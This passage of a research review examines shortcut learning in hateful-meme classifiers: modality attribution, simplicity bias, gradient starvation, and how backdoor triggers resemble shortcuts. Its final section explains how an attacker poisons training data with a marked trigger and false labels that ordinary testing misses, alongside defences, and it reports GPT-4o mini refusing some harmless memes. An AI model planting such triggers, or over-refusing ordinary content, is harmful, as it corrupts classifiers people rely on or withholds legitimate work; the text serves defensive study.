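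The printed formula also leaves out the step of ignoring signs. Suppose one word raises the score by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.2 and the picture raises it by 0.1. The text share is 83% if we ignore the signs and 50% if the two words partly cancel. If the researchers used the printed formula, captions could have changed the share by causing more cancellation, without making the picture more important.

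### Why summed gradients favour the picture

Hee and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Aggarwal and colleagues. They measured gradients, which indicate how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. They added up the gradients for each modality and averaged the sums over 500 validation memes from Hateful Memes:

| Model | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 3.18 | 4.10 |
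| ViLBERT, pretrained on image-text pairs | 3.13 | 4.15 |
| VisualBERT | 3.01 | 7.71 |
| VisualBERT, pretrained on image-text pairs | 3.11 | 6.44 |

The picture has the larger sum for every model, but it also has more inputs, with 100 regions per picture and an average of 14 words per text. Dividing VisualBERT's sums by these counts gives about 0.21 per word and 0.08 per region, so the text has the larger average. Hee and colleagues mention the unequal counts as a possible reason for their result.

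The average per input is also an unfair measure, because many of the 100 regions overlap. Several of them may share the influence of one face, and each then looks less important than it would alone.

How the researchers normalised the gradients may add to the problem. They divided the gradients by their magnitude to put both modalities on one scale. If they did this separately for each modality, the sum can be at most the square root of the number of inputs, which is 3.7 for 14 words and 10 for 100 regions. All the averages in the table are below these limits. With separate normalisation, the sums would show how evenly the gradients are spread within a modality, not which modality matters more.

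Aggarwal and colleagues cite Cuo and colleagues (2022) for a gradient-based result that pictures mattered twice as much as text in memes about COVID-19. A similar objection may apply to this result. Parcalabescu and Frank argue more generally that adding up gradients does not meaningfully measure how much each modality contributes.

This removes most of the evidence that these classifiers relied more on pictures, but it does not prove that they relied on text. Hee et al. and Aggarwal et al. measured different models, and Aggarwal et al. averaged over three datasets. The confounder results are better evidence, and they suggest that UNITER and the RoBERTa-ResNet model depended mainly on the text. Calculating Shapley shares for VisualBERT on Hateful Memes, with equal numbers of text and picture inputs, would settle more of the disagreement.

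### Using both is not the same as combining them

A text share of 50% does not show whether a model combines the text with the picture. The two get equal credit if each raises the score by 0.4 regardless of the other, and also if neither has any effect alone but together they raise it by 0.8.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a test that separates these cases, called empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP). It replaces a model's scores with those of the closest model that only adds a text score to a picture score. The researchers first run the original model on every text in the test set with every picture. For each meme, they then calculate

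EMAP score = average for its text + average for its picture − overall average

If the model does worse after this change, combining the picture with the text was helping it. The table shows the calculation for two sets of four invented memes, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Meme | Original score | EMAP score |
|---|---|---|
| *Set 1: swapped texts* | | |
| Skunk, "love the way you smell today" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
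| Tumbleweed, "look how many people love you" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Skunk, "look how many people love you" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Tumbleweed, "love the way you smell today" | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *Set 2: benign confounders* | | |
| Skunk, "love the way you smell today" | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Roses, "love the way you smell today" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Skunk, "skunks have a very particular smell" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Roses, "skunks have a very particular smell" | 0.1 | −0.1 |

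In the first set, EMAP removes everything that distinguished mean memes from harmless ones. In the second set, every label stays correct, because adding a score for the picture to a score for the text is enough to separate memes from their benign confounders. A classifier could therefore do well on Hateful Memes and lose little performance under EMAP.

Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on tasks that require both modalities, and LXMERT's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 70.3% to 40.5%. They then tried seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging a tweet's sentiment or an Instagram post's purpose. In six of them, the best model's performance barely fell. On one sentiment task, the best model had an accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a simple additive model. It still had 80.7% after EMAP, so almost all of its advantage came from better use of each modality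 separately, not from combining picture and text.

None of these tasks involved memes, but *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on HarMeme. Its classifier processes CLIP's encodings of the text and the picture separately and combines them only by adding the resulting scores. On the COVID-19 memes its F1 was 78.7, close to the 80.8 of MOMENTA, a classifier that Pramanick and colleagues designed to relate picture and text. On the political memes it did better than MOMENTA. Relating the picture to the text therefore seems to help little on HarMeme, at least with models of this kind.

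### When the text is missing

Breiteneder and colleagues also removed the extracted text from part of the test set. With text left for only 10% of the COVID-19 memes, MOMENTA's F1 fell from 80.8 to 43.0, while their additive classifier's fell from 78.7 to 61.0. The F1 of a version of their classifier that merges the two encodings before processing them fell from 80.8 to 17.3.

They interpret such drops as evidence of strong reliance on text. The 17.3 appears to be the F1 for the harmful class alone, because even a classifier that gives every meme the same label has a higher macro F1. If the merged version had labeled every meme without text harmless, it could have found at most a tenth of the harmful memes, and its F1 could not have exceeded about 18. It therefore probably gave nearly all of these memes the same label. That can happen either because the model needs the words or because its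 training data contained no empty texts and it responds to them arbitrarily.

Missing or garbled text is a practical problem too. On HarMeme, the best of three free OCR programs had a word error rate of 52%. When Breiteneder and colleagues used that program's output in a version of the task with three harm levels, MOMENTA's F1 fell from 52.1 to 40.8 and their own classifier's from 54.2 to 50.0.

Their classifier's robustness does not prove that it understands pictures better, since CLIP could still read the words printed on the memes.

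### Image-only models that read

The same problem affects comparisons between text-only and image-only classifiers. In 2020, text-only classifiers did much better than image-only ones on Hateful Memes. But in *Unpacking Hateful Memes*, an image-only CLIP classifier has an AUROC of 79.6 and a text-only one has 63.0. On HarMeme's COVID-19 memes, the scores are 92.4 and 86.7. The paper attributes the image-only classifier's advantage to CLIP's ability to read the text in the image. CLIP's text encoder also seems to be poor at detecting hate, since BERT scored 69.0 in 2020 using only the text.

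An image-only classifier that reads the printed words can in principle solve same-text pairs, because its input includes both the words and the picture behind them.

Wagle, Khanal and Adhikari (2026), in *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026*, dealt with this by blurring the words in a set of Nepali memes. They report macro F1 for detecting hate:

| Input | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.646 |
| Original image | 0.595 |
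| Image with blurred words | 0.554 |
| Text and original image | 0.683 |
| Text and image with blurred words | 0.644 |

The model given both the image and the text did better than the text-only model, but the difference disappeared when the words in the image were blurred. The image may have helped mainly by giving the model a second copy of the words, perhaps including some that the OCR software had missed. However, all the published accuracies are multiples of 1/134, which suggests a test set of 134 memes. The text-only model would then have labelled 97 correctly and the model with the original image 94, so the differences may be due to chance.

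Wagle and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.31 between text density and the behaviour of the model that saw only images with blurred words. Blurred words still show how much space the text takes up. This is a rare hint that a meme classifier responds to the amount of text, but the correlation explains only about 10% of the variation and does not show that text density caused the predictions.

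### Refusals by a vision-language model

One modality might also override the other in a vision-language model that refuses certain inputs. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, an older model, to classify 500 memes from Hateful Memes. It refused 144 of them. They then sent those 144 images without the separate text, asking only for an analysis of the image, and the model refused 72. They concluded that pictures had triggered half of the original refusals and texts the other half, through two filters that each ignore the other modality.

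The experiment does not cleanly separate refusals caused by the picture from refusals caused by the text. The images seem to have kept their printed words, so a word could have caused a refusal that the researchers attributed to the picture. The researchers also changed the instruction from judging hatefulness to describing an image, which could explain why the model answered some of the requests. A refusal that disappears without the text may have depended on the text and picture together. A better test would keep the instruction the same and compare the model's responses to the full meme, the text alone, and the picture with the words removed.

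Some cases suggest that the model is oversensitive. It refused a popular, harmless picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing. It also refused a harmless meme with the text "indians evolution after 15august1947", but described the image when asked about the image alone. These cases don't show how often one modality overrides the other.

### When is reliance on the text a shortcut?

A classifier can rely on the text without using a shortcut. If a meme's text is a slur or a call to attack a group, the picture may add nothing to the label. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* gives an example from HarMeme whose text makes the harm clear on its own by referring to drinking a bottle of disinfectant. A text share of 83% would be reasonable for such a meme, but for "love the way you smell today" it could mean that the classifier had failed to account for what the picture adds.

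Reliance on text becomes a shortcut when the same text can be harmful with one picture and harmless with another. Researchers could test for this with pairs of such memes, counting a pair as solved only if the classifier labels both correctly. A text-only rule would solve no pairs, and random guessing would solve a quarter of them. This measure would show progress on memes that need the picture more clearly than accuracy on the whole test set, which unimodal hate and descriptive captions can raise.

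MAMI and HarMeme have no benign confounders of this kind, so it is unclear how often the text alone is enough to label a meme in these datasets. Annotators could find out by labelling each text without its picture. A text-only decision may be justified when their answers match the official label, but the picture matters when they disagree or cannot decide. A classifier's modality share on the memes that need the picture would be much more informative than an average over the whole dataset.

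## When several cues predict the label, which one is learned?

When several cues predict the label in the training data, neural networks tend to learn whichever is easiest to extract. Once that cue fits the data, they learn much less about the others. The evidence comes mostly from artificial images, photographs and plain text. In the broadest comparison, on text alone, harmfulness was among the weakest of 37 features. There appears to be no equivalent experiment on memes.

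### A preference for simple cues

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three kinds of network on drawings of simple objects in which colour, size, shape and orientation all matched the label. Any one of the four was enough for a perfect score. They then tested the networks on drawings that mixed the cues, such as an object with the colour of one class and the shape of another. All three kinds classified these drawings mainly by colour. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size.

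When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label in photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity. A meme classifier might also rely on ethnicity if the harmful memes in its training data mostly showed people of one ethnicity.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to the complexity of each rule, measured by the length of its shortest description. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

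*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs. By this measure, the rule "harmful if the text has more than 15 words" is simpler than "harmful if it has between 12 and 22 words", because its boundary needs one piece instead of two.

In one of their experiments, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random did not change the networks' outputs, even though one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

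The preference can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues created artificial data in which a simple feature could classify 95% of examples correctly and complex features could each classify all of them. Small networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks scored 100%.

### How one cue starves another

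Training changes a model's weights in proportion to its remaining error. If one cue removes most of the error early, little error remains to strengthen the weights on other cues. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. A difference in scale between cues has a similar effect.

Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, is enough to show this. Suppose the length feature is +3 for long texts and −3 for short ones, and the meaning feature is +1 for harmful memes and −1 for harmless ones. As in the earlier table of long and harmful memes, the two always agree in the training data. The model computes

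score = w_length × length + w_meaning × meaning

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Both weights start at 0, so the model gives every meme a 0.5 probability of being harmful. For a harmful meme, the error is 1 minus this probability, or 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent adds 0.1 × error × feature to each weight. The first step adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 to the weight on length and 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 to the weight on meaning. Harmless memes produce the same changes because both their features and their errors have the opposite sign.

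A harmful meme now has a score of 3 × 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. The error has fallen to 0.38, so the next step is smaller. The last column shows the weight on meaning for a model that never receives the length.

| Step | Error before the step | Weight on length | Weight on meaning | Weight on meaning, without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.263 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
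| 3 | 0.294 | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.38 | 0.46 | 2.19 |

After 100 steps, the weight on meaning is about a fifth of what it would have been without the length cue. Because the length feature has a larger scale, its weight is three times as large as the weight on meaning, and the model then multiplies it by 3 instead of 1. Length therefore contributes nine times as much to the score as meaning. A long, harmless meme gets a score of about 3.7, so the model gives it a 98% probability of being harmful.

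The result changes if 10% of the memes are exceptions, half of them long and harmless and half short and harmful. The model still relies mostly on length at first, but its errors on the exceptions keep increasing the weight on meaning. After about 100 training steps, meaning outweighs length and the model labels every meme correctly. If training stopped after 20 steps, the model would still get every exception wrong.

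*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyzes a simplified neural network with two features of unequal strength that affect overlapping sets of examples. It proves that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network whose output is close to a linear function of its parameters.

The paper also tests a penalty on large scores, which stops the dominant feature from removing nearly all the error. On photographs of celebrities, a network that classified people by hair colour was right 94.6% of the time on average but only 40.4% for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training data. A version of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to 83.2% but lowered the average to 91.6%.

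A second test used coloured digits. Colour matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, and the penalty raised it to 68.4%. This is weaker evidence of starvation, because a network that learned whichever cue predicted better would also have learned colour. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. The researchers also used the test data to tune the settings.

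The penalty would not help when the logistic example has no exceptions. Length and meaning then always agree, so every step changes their weights in the same 3-to-1 ratio, with or without the penalty.

### Predictive cues and available cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two reasons a network might use a feature: its predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, they made a feature more available by increasing its scale and less available by passing it through extra layers of calculation that the network had to undo.

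When two features were each right 90% of the time, networks preferred the one with the larger scale. When one feature's scale was 64 times the other's, networks relied on the larger one more than the best possible classifier would, even though it was right only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the larger feature.

Hermann and colleagues found the same with images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours each helped predict the label. The network ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape, even when the smaller one's colour predicted the label better. In photographs of birds, networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Removing parts of the background, or its colour, improved accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings.

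Even a tiny cue can be easy to extract. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every training photograph, with the same position and colour for every photograph in a class. ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 94.0% to 15.6%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Hermann and colleagues also derive how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let a be a feature's scale and μ the number for which Φ(μ) equals the feature's predictivity, where Φ is the bell-curve function from the section on text length. According to their approximation, the network relies more on the feature with the larger product a × μ.

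For example, suppose meaning has a scale of 1 and is right 90% of the time, so its product is 1.28. If a length cue with a scale of 2 is right 80% of the time, its product is 1.68 and the network relies more on length. If the length cue is right only 70% of the time, its product is 1.05 and the network relies more on meaning.

The theory predicts no such bias for linear models, and they showed little in the experiments. The logistic regression above is also linear, but it favoured length because the two features agreed in every training example, so only their scale determined how the model divided the weight between them. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the features sometimes disagreed. A linear model trained for long enough can then correct for a difference in scale, as it did with the 10% of exceptions.

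Meme classifiers are deep, nonlinear networks, so we would expect availability to matter for them. A meme's meaning is probably less available than surface cues such as a website's name, which is a fixed string, or text length, which affects every layer that averages over words. Whether "love the way you smell today" is an insult depends on the picture, so the network has to combine the text and image before it can use the meaning. Nobody seems to have measured this difference in availability.

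### Fast and slow modalities

A network can also underuse a whole modality if it learns the other one faster. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) compared joint training with separate training. Their joint network has one encoder per modality and a final layer that uses both encoders' outputs, which Kiela and colleagues would call middle fusion. For separate training, they train one network on each modality and average the networks' scores.

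On CREMA-D, a set of video clips of actors expressing emotions, the joint network had an accuracy of 56.7%. Two networks trained on the pictures alone scored 62.8%, so adding sound to the joint network lowered accuracy overall. One picture network and one sound network, trained separately, scored 71.1% together. Both the pictures and the sound contained useful information, but joint training did not use it well.

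In a more extreme test, the two "modalities" were photographs of the same class, one drawn from 5% of a collection and the other from the remaining 95%. The joint network scored 34.0%, while two networks trained only on the larger set scored 78.5%. Networks fit the small set faster, although what they learn from it generalizes less well to new photographs. Once they have fitted it, little error remains to drive learning from the larger set, as in the logistic example.

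The results for memes are different. On Hateful Memes, Burenko and Vetrov report these accuracies:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture network, trained separately | 51.4% |
| Text network, trained separately | 71.3% |
| Joint network | 72.4% |
| Picture encoder from the joint network, tested alone | 53.8% |
| Text encoder from the joint network, tested alone | 72.2% |

Joint training did not make either encoder worse, so there is no sign of the neglect found on CREMA-D. But the full joint network did only 0.2 points better than its own text encoder. Burenko and Vetrov say it is unclear whether the network learned from both modalities or the picture merely slowed the fitting of the text, which can prevent overfitting. The low picture-only scores are also hard to interpret, because the dataset's design makes many memes impossible to classify from the picture alone.

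### A strength for each text feature

In 2026 a researcher tested which of two competing features a language model learns, using 37 features of plain text. Each had two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and lying or telling the truth. For one pair of features, the researcher trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. It sorted these by language.

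The 37 features form 666 pairs, and the researcher could build suitable passages for 663 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right two feature values. Both classes covered the same topics. The researcher trained classifiers on each pair twice, swapping how the values were combined (for example, English prose against Spanish code, then English code against Spanish prose).

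The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, in two ways. Fine-tuning trained the whole model to answer with the right category. Probing left the model unchanged and trained a small linear classifier on its internal activations, averaged over the passage.

The margin of a contest is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows one feature instead of the other on the two kinds of test passage. The researcher found that one number per feature, its strength, was enough to predict most margins:

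margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The difference between two players' chess ratings predicts the result in the same way. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the predicted margin would be 5, or odds of about 148 to 1 that the classifier follows language.

To test the strengths, the researcher fitted them without one pair and predicted that pair's winner. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. If feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

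Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits ("h4t3"), were among the strongest features. Both affect the whole passage. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. "Harmfulness" here means advice that would probably hurt someone who followed it. This differs from the harm label of a meme, but both depend on what the text means rather than on any particular word.

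Text length was not one of the 37 features, so the study does not show how it would rank. The researcher did check whether accidental differences in length had decided the contests, but length predicted the winner only 53% of the time.

For probes, a feature's strength largely reflects how much it changes the activations. Suppose that feature A shifts the activations by a vector a in one direction or the other, and feature B by a vector b. A linear probe trained on passages where the two agree points roughly along a + b. On a passage where they disagree, its score is proportional to

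(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

so the feature with the longer vector wins. With lengths of 3 and 1, as in the logistic example, the squares are 9 and 1, the same ratio as the two features' contributions to the score.

Which cue the model learned in fine-tuning depended less on how much the cue changed the activations. Fine-tuned models relied on several marks planted by a program, such as the random string "xq7#Kp2v", much more than the marks' effect on the activations would suggest. The researcher suspects that fine-tuning teaches the model to attend to such marks even when they appear only once, but could not identify the cause.

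Assigning each feature a single strength does not explain every result. The model learned mood when it was fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when the classes were confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones. Fine-tuning was also unstable when the competing features had similar strengths, and about 40% of those runs produced a model that gave almost every passage the same label.

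### Helping the intended feature win

The researcher tried several ways to get a model to learn the weaker feature instead of the stronger one. One was to use a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. In this model, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmfulness considerably and the others less. The results for probes were generally weaker.

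Another approach was to name the intended feature in the prompt, for example by asking the model to classify passages by how many figures they contain and to ignore everything else. This usually made a fine-tuned model rely more on the named feature, and with the 27-billion-parameter model it worked even when that feature was lying. It barely affected the probes, so naming the feature changed the model's answers but had little effect on how it represented the passage. A developer who fine-tunes a vision-language model on memes could try including the definition of hate in the training prompt.

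Making the weaker feature more extreme, such as by turning every sentence into an obvious lie, also affected fine-tuned models more than probes. On average, it multiplied the odds of following that feature by about 40 for fine-tuned models but only about 1.25 for probes. In many contests, the stronger feature's lead was too large for either change to reverse.

The most direct remedy was to add training examples in which the features disagree. The number of such examples mattered more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, the researcher trained on three of the four feature combinations, labelled by the intended feature, and tested on the fourth. This corrected the classifier's answers for 69% of feature pairs. It consistently failed when the original margin was above about 12.7, mostly for safety-related features such as lying.

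These failures are unsurprising because three of the four combinations are not enough to determine the rule, as in the earlier example of long and harmful memes. The training data need to include examples of all four.

The study covers only text, and most of its results come from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, although the ranking of features was similar in several other models. AI systems wrote most of the code, and the researcher did not review it in detail. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct. The third-cell result and the exact strengths are less certain than the general finding that some features consistently beat others, which the experiments with images also support.

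### Pictures and text in competition

The closest image-text counterpart is *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), which tested models that choose a robot's actions from camera images and a written instruction. In some training scenes, the layout of the objects also identified the task, so the model could succeed without reading the instruction. When given a different instruction in those scenes, the model never carried it out. It was able to use the text, since it completed the instructed task 97% of the time in a scene where only the instruction identified the task.

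In another test, every training image contained a coloured square that identified the task, but the model did not learn to use it. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the instruction, which already fitted the data. Together, the two results suggest that models do not always favour text or always favour images, and that a model may ignore a perfectly predictive cue if it already has another. A second family of models still followed the changed instruction in 28% of trials, so the training method matters too.

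Other experiments present conflicting pictures and text to models that have already been trained. They measure which source determines an answer, not which cue the model learns. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, asked four such models questions to which a passage and a picture gave different answers. They also blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages to make each source less reliable. A simple sum predicted the models' preferences well:

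preference = text weight × text evidence + picture weight × picture evidence + prior preference

The researchers estimated the evidence from each source by showing the model that source alone. The sum of the two estimates explained 69–86% of the variation in preference, depending on the model. A rule that follows only the source that made the model more confident explained 45–61%.

The formula shows why a model can follow the text without favouring it. Suppose the text supports "grey" with a strength of 3, the picture supports "blue" with a strength of 2, and the model has no prior preference for either answer. Even if the model gives the text a weight of 1 and the picture a weight of 1.2, "grey" wins by 3 to 2.4. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) likewise found that six open models had no fixed preference for text or pictures, and that the more influential source depended on the task and the model.

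In these tests, each source alone supports an answer. Classifying memes such as the skunk and tumbleweed examples can require more than adding up a separate score for each source.

Training can change how much a model relies on misleading text. *Words or Vision* (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models on 1,000 examples, some with corrupted or irrelevant text. Accuracy on questions with corrupted text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%. The training set also included text-only questions, because without them the models could learn to reject useful text as well.

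## How do backdoor triggers and shortcuts interact?

Backdoor triggers and shortcuts are both features that predict the label but are irrelevant to the task. They differ in where they come from, how often they occur and how reliably they predict the label. Balancing a dataset to remove a shortcut can raise the share of poisoned examples, and a shortcut can make a backdoor attack look more successful than it is. Most of the evidence comes from photographs and plain text, and very little from memes.

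### Origin, rarity and purity

A shortcut usually arises by accident, for example through the search terms researchers use to gather memes, whereas an attacker plants a trigger on purpose. Shortcuts are often common and have many exceptions. A trigger is rare, but nearly every training example that contains it has the same label.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 memes, half of them harmful. The text is long in 80% of the harmful memes and 20% of the harmless ones. An attacker marks 100 of the long, harmful memes and changes their labels to "harmless":

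| Memes | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Long text, no mark | 3,900 | 1,000 |
| Long text, marked | 0 | 100 |
| Short text | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Long text now predicts harm 78% of the time (3,900 of 5,000) instead of 80%. The mark predicts "harmless" every time.

The mark alone is almost useless for classifying the whole collection. The rule "harmful unless marked" gets 50% of the labels right, compared with 79% for "harmful if long". But a classifier that already reads every meme correctly still disagrees with the labels on the 100 marked memes, so learning the mark raises its training accuracy from 99% to 100%. Its errors on those memes are large because their length and meaning both suggest "harmful", and large errors cause large changes in the weights. The mark may also be easy to learn, since fine-tuned language models readily picked up planted strings in experiments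 that made text features compete, while harmfulness was among the weakest features.

Ordinary testing would not reveal that a classifier has learned the trigger. If researchers split the poisoned collection at random, the test set also contains memes with the trigger and false labels, so a classifier that learned the trigger scores slightly higher than one that labels every meme correctly. On a test set without the trigger, the two classifiers can score the same.

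Rare, pure features also occur without an attacker. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024), a study of plain text, looks for words that are uncommon but strongly tied to one label, such as the name of the director Nolan in film reviews. It measures the tie by pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [P(feature and label) / (P(feature) × P(label))]

In the poisoned collection, the PMI of the mark and "harmless" is log₂ [0.01 / (0.01 × 0.51)], or 0.97. The PMI of long text and "harmful" is only 0.67, although long text is 50 times as common as the mark. The study adds such words to datasets to protect them, so that models trained on the data generalise poorly.

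A rare cue's purity is only one factor in how well a network learns it. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, for images, the pattern's magnitude, the network's architecture and the training algorithm also matter.

### Balancing the data can concentrate the poison

To remove a length shortcut, a researcher might draw equal numbers of memes from the four combinations of length and label. The smallest group in the poisoned collection has 1,000 memes, so the balanced set has 4,000. About 91 of the 100 marked memes would remain, because they are all in the small group of long memes labelled harmless, and their share of the data would rise from 1% to 2.3%. Giving extra weight during training to memes that don't fit the shortcut would have a similar effect.

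This happens because the poisoned memes look like useful exceptions to the length rule. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) points out that correcting a shortcut normally assumes the labels are right, but an attacker may have falsified them. Its defence for text classifiers trains a deliberately weak model, which tends to learn the trigger, alongside the main one. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities, a method called product of experts.

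Suppose the main model classifies a marked meme correctly and gives the false label "harmless" a probability of 0.10, while the weak model has learned the trigger and gives it 0.98. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the results so they sum to 1 gives "harmless" about 0.84. The error relative to the false label is then 0.16 instead of 0.90, so training on this meme pushes the main model much less towards learning the trigger. The remaining error still pushes it towards the false label, so the method also includes a step to reduce the effect of noisy labels.

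*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It adds a parallel branch to the network to capture the trigger, then removes the branch after training. In a meme classifier, a weak model or extra branch might also capture slurs, which are easy to learn but often legitimate evidence of hate. The main model could then learn too little about them.

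Such exchanges between the two fields are still uncommon. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) found only a few studies that treat triggers as spurious correlations. One is *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023), which proposes a defence for text.

### Can the data alone expose a trigger?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then shifted the trained network's predictions towards "cat".

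The same photographs could instead have come from owners who dress up their cats. The training data would be identical, so a detector that uses only the data would have to give the same answer in both cases and would be wrong in one of them.

Some features work as triggers even though nobody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers made classifiers more likely to predict "deer". Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors. Scanners designed for planted triggers found at most 65. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) identifies objects that often appear together in collections such as ImageNet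 and relabels the pictures to create training data for research on physical triggers.

The website names in MAMI may act like backdoor triggers, because some websites supplied only misogynous memes. From the data alone, a detector could not distinguish a link between name and label created by an attack from one created by the way the researchers gathered the memes. Removing the names is the remedy in both cases, since a website's name should not determine the label. But a rare slur can also appear only in misogynous memes, and removing it would discard real evidence.

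Relabelling supplies some of the missing information. New annotators agreed with 84.7% of the official labels in Hateful Memes. At that rate, they would dispute about 1,515 of the 9,900 honest labels in the invented collection and 85 of the 100 false ones, so only about one dispute in 19 would come from the attack. Grouping the memes by feature would make the attack much easier to see, because annotators would dispute 85% of the labels on marked memes and 15% of the others. But relabelling would not expose the hats, because the cat photographs have correct labels.

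### Testing the assumptions

Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions behind existing defences and explain how each can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal representations | An attacker who knows the defence can avoid this |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | A hat can break the rule and still look natural |
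| Poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones | They may help if their labels are correct |
| Common features are enough to classify clean examples well | Many useful features are rare |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, they let g(k) be a network's average output on examples with a feature when its training set contains k other examples with that feature. The output measures how clearly the network favours the example's label. Strength is the change from one more training example:

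s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If the average output rises from 2.0 with 50 marked training images to 2.1 with 51, the mark's strength at 50 is 0.1.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of eight attack settings, they trained 100,000 networks, each on a random part of the data, usually half, and estimated how much each training image affected the networks' output on every other image. In seven settings, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.999.

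In the remaining setting, the AUROC was only 0.61. The attack had poisoned 5% of the images, so even a random half of them contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference. When the researchers trained the networks on 30% of the images instead, the AUROC rose to 0.993. Whether the trigger counts as the strongest feature therefore depends partly on how much data the networks are trained on.

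These scores come from a check that requires knowing which images are poisoned, which a defender would not know. The practical algorithm has to search for them, and its AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. When the researchers removed the 10% of images it ranked most suspicious (20% in the heavily poisoned setting) and retrained, accuracy on marked test images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 points. A rival defence based on the third assumption in the table did slightly better on marked images in six settings, but it reached only 71% in one setting where the poisoned images had correct labels.

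This method would probably miss a length shortcut. If 5,000 training memes have long text, adding one more changes almost nothing, so the measured strength is close to zero. The method is better suited to rare features such as a particular watermark.

### How little of a picture is enough?

Another approach is to look for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's output. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, find it with a mask m that has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with noise. A search adjusts the mask to minimise

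change in output + α × size of mask + β × roughness of mask

where α and β set the importance of a small, smooth mask. The researchers treat an image as suspicious if its mask is unusually small.

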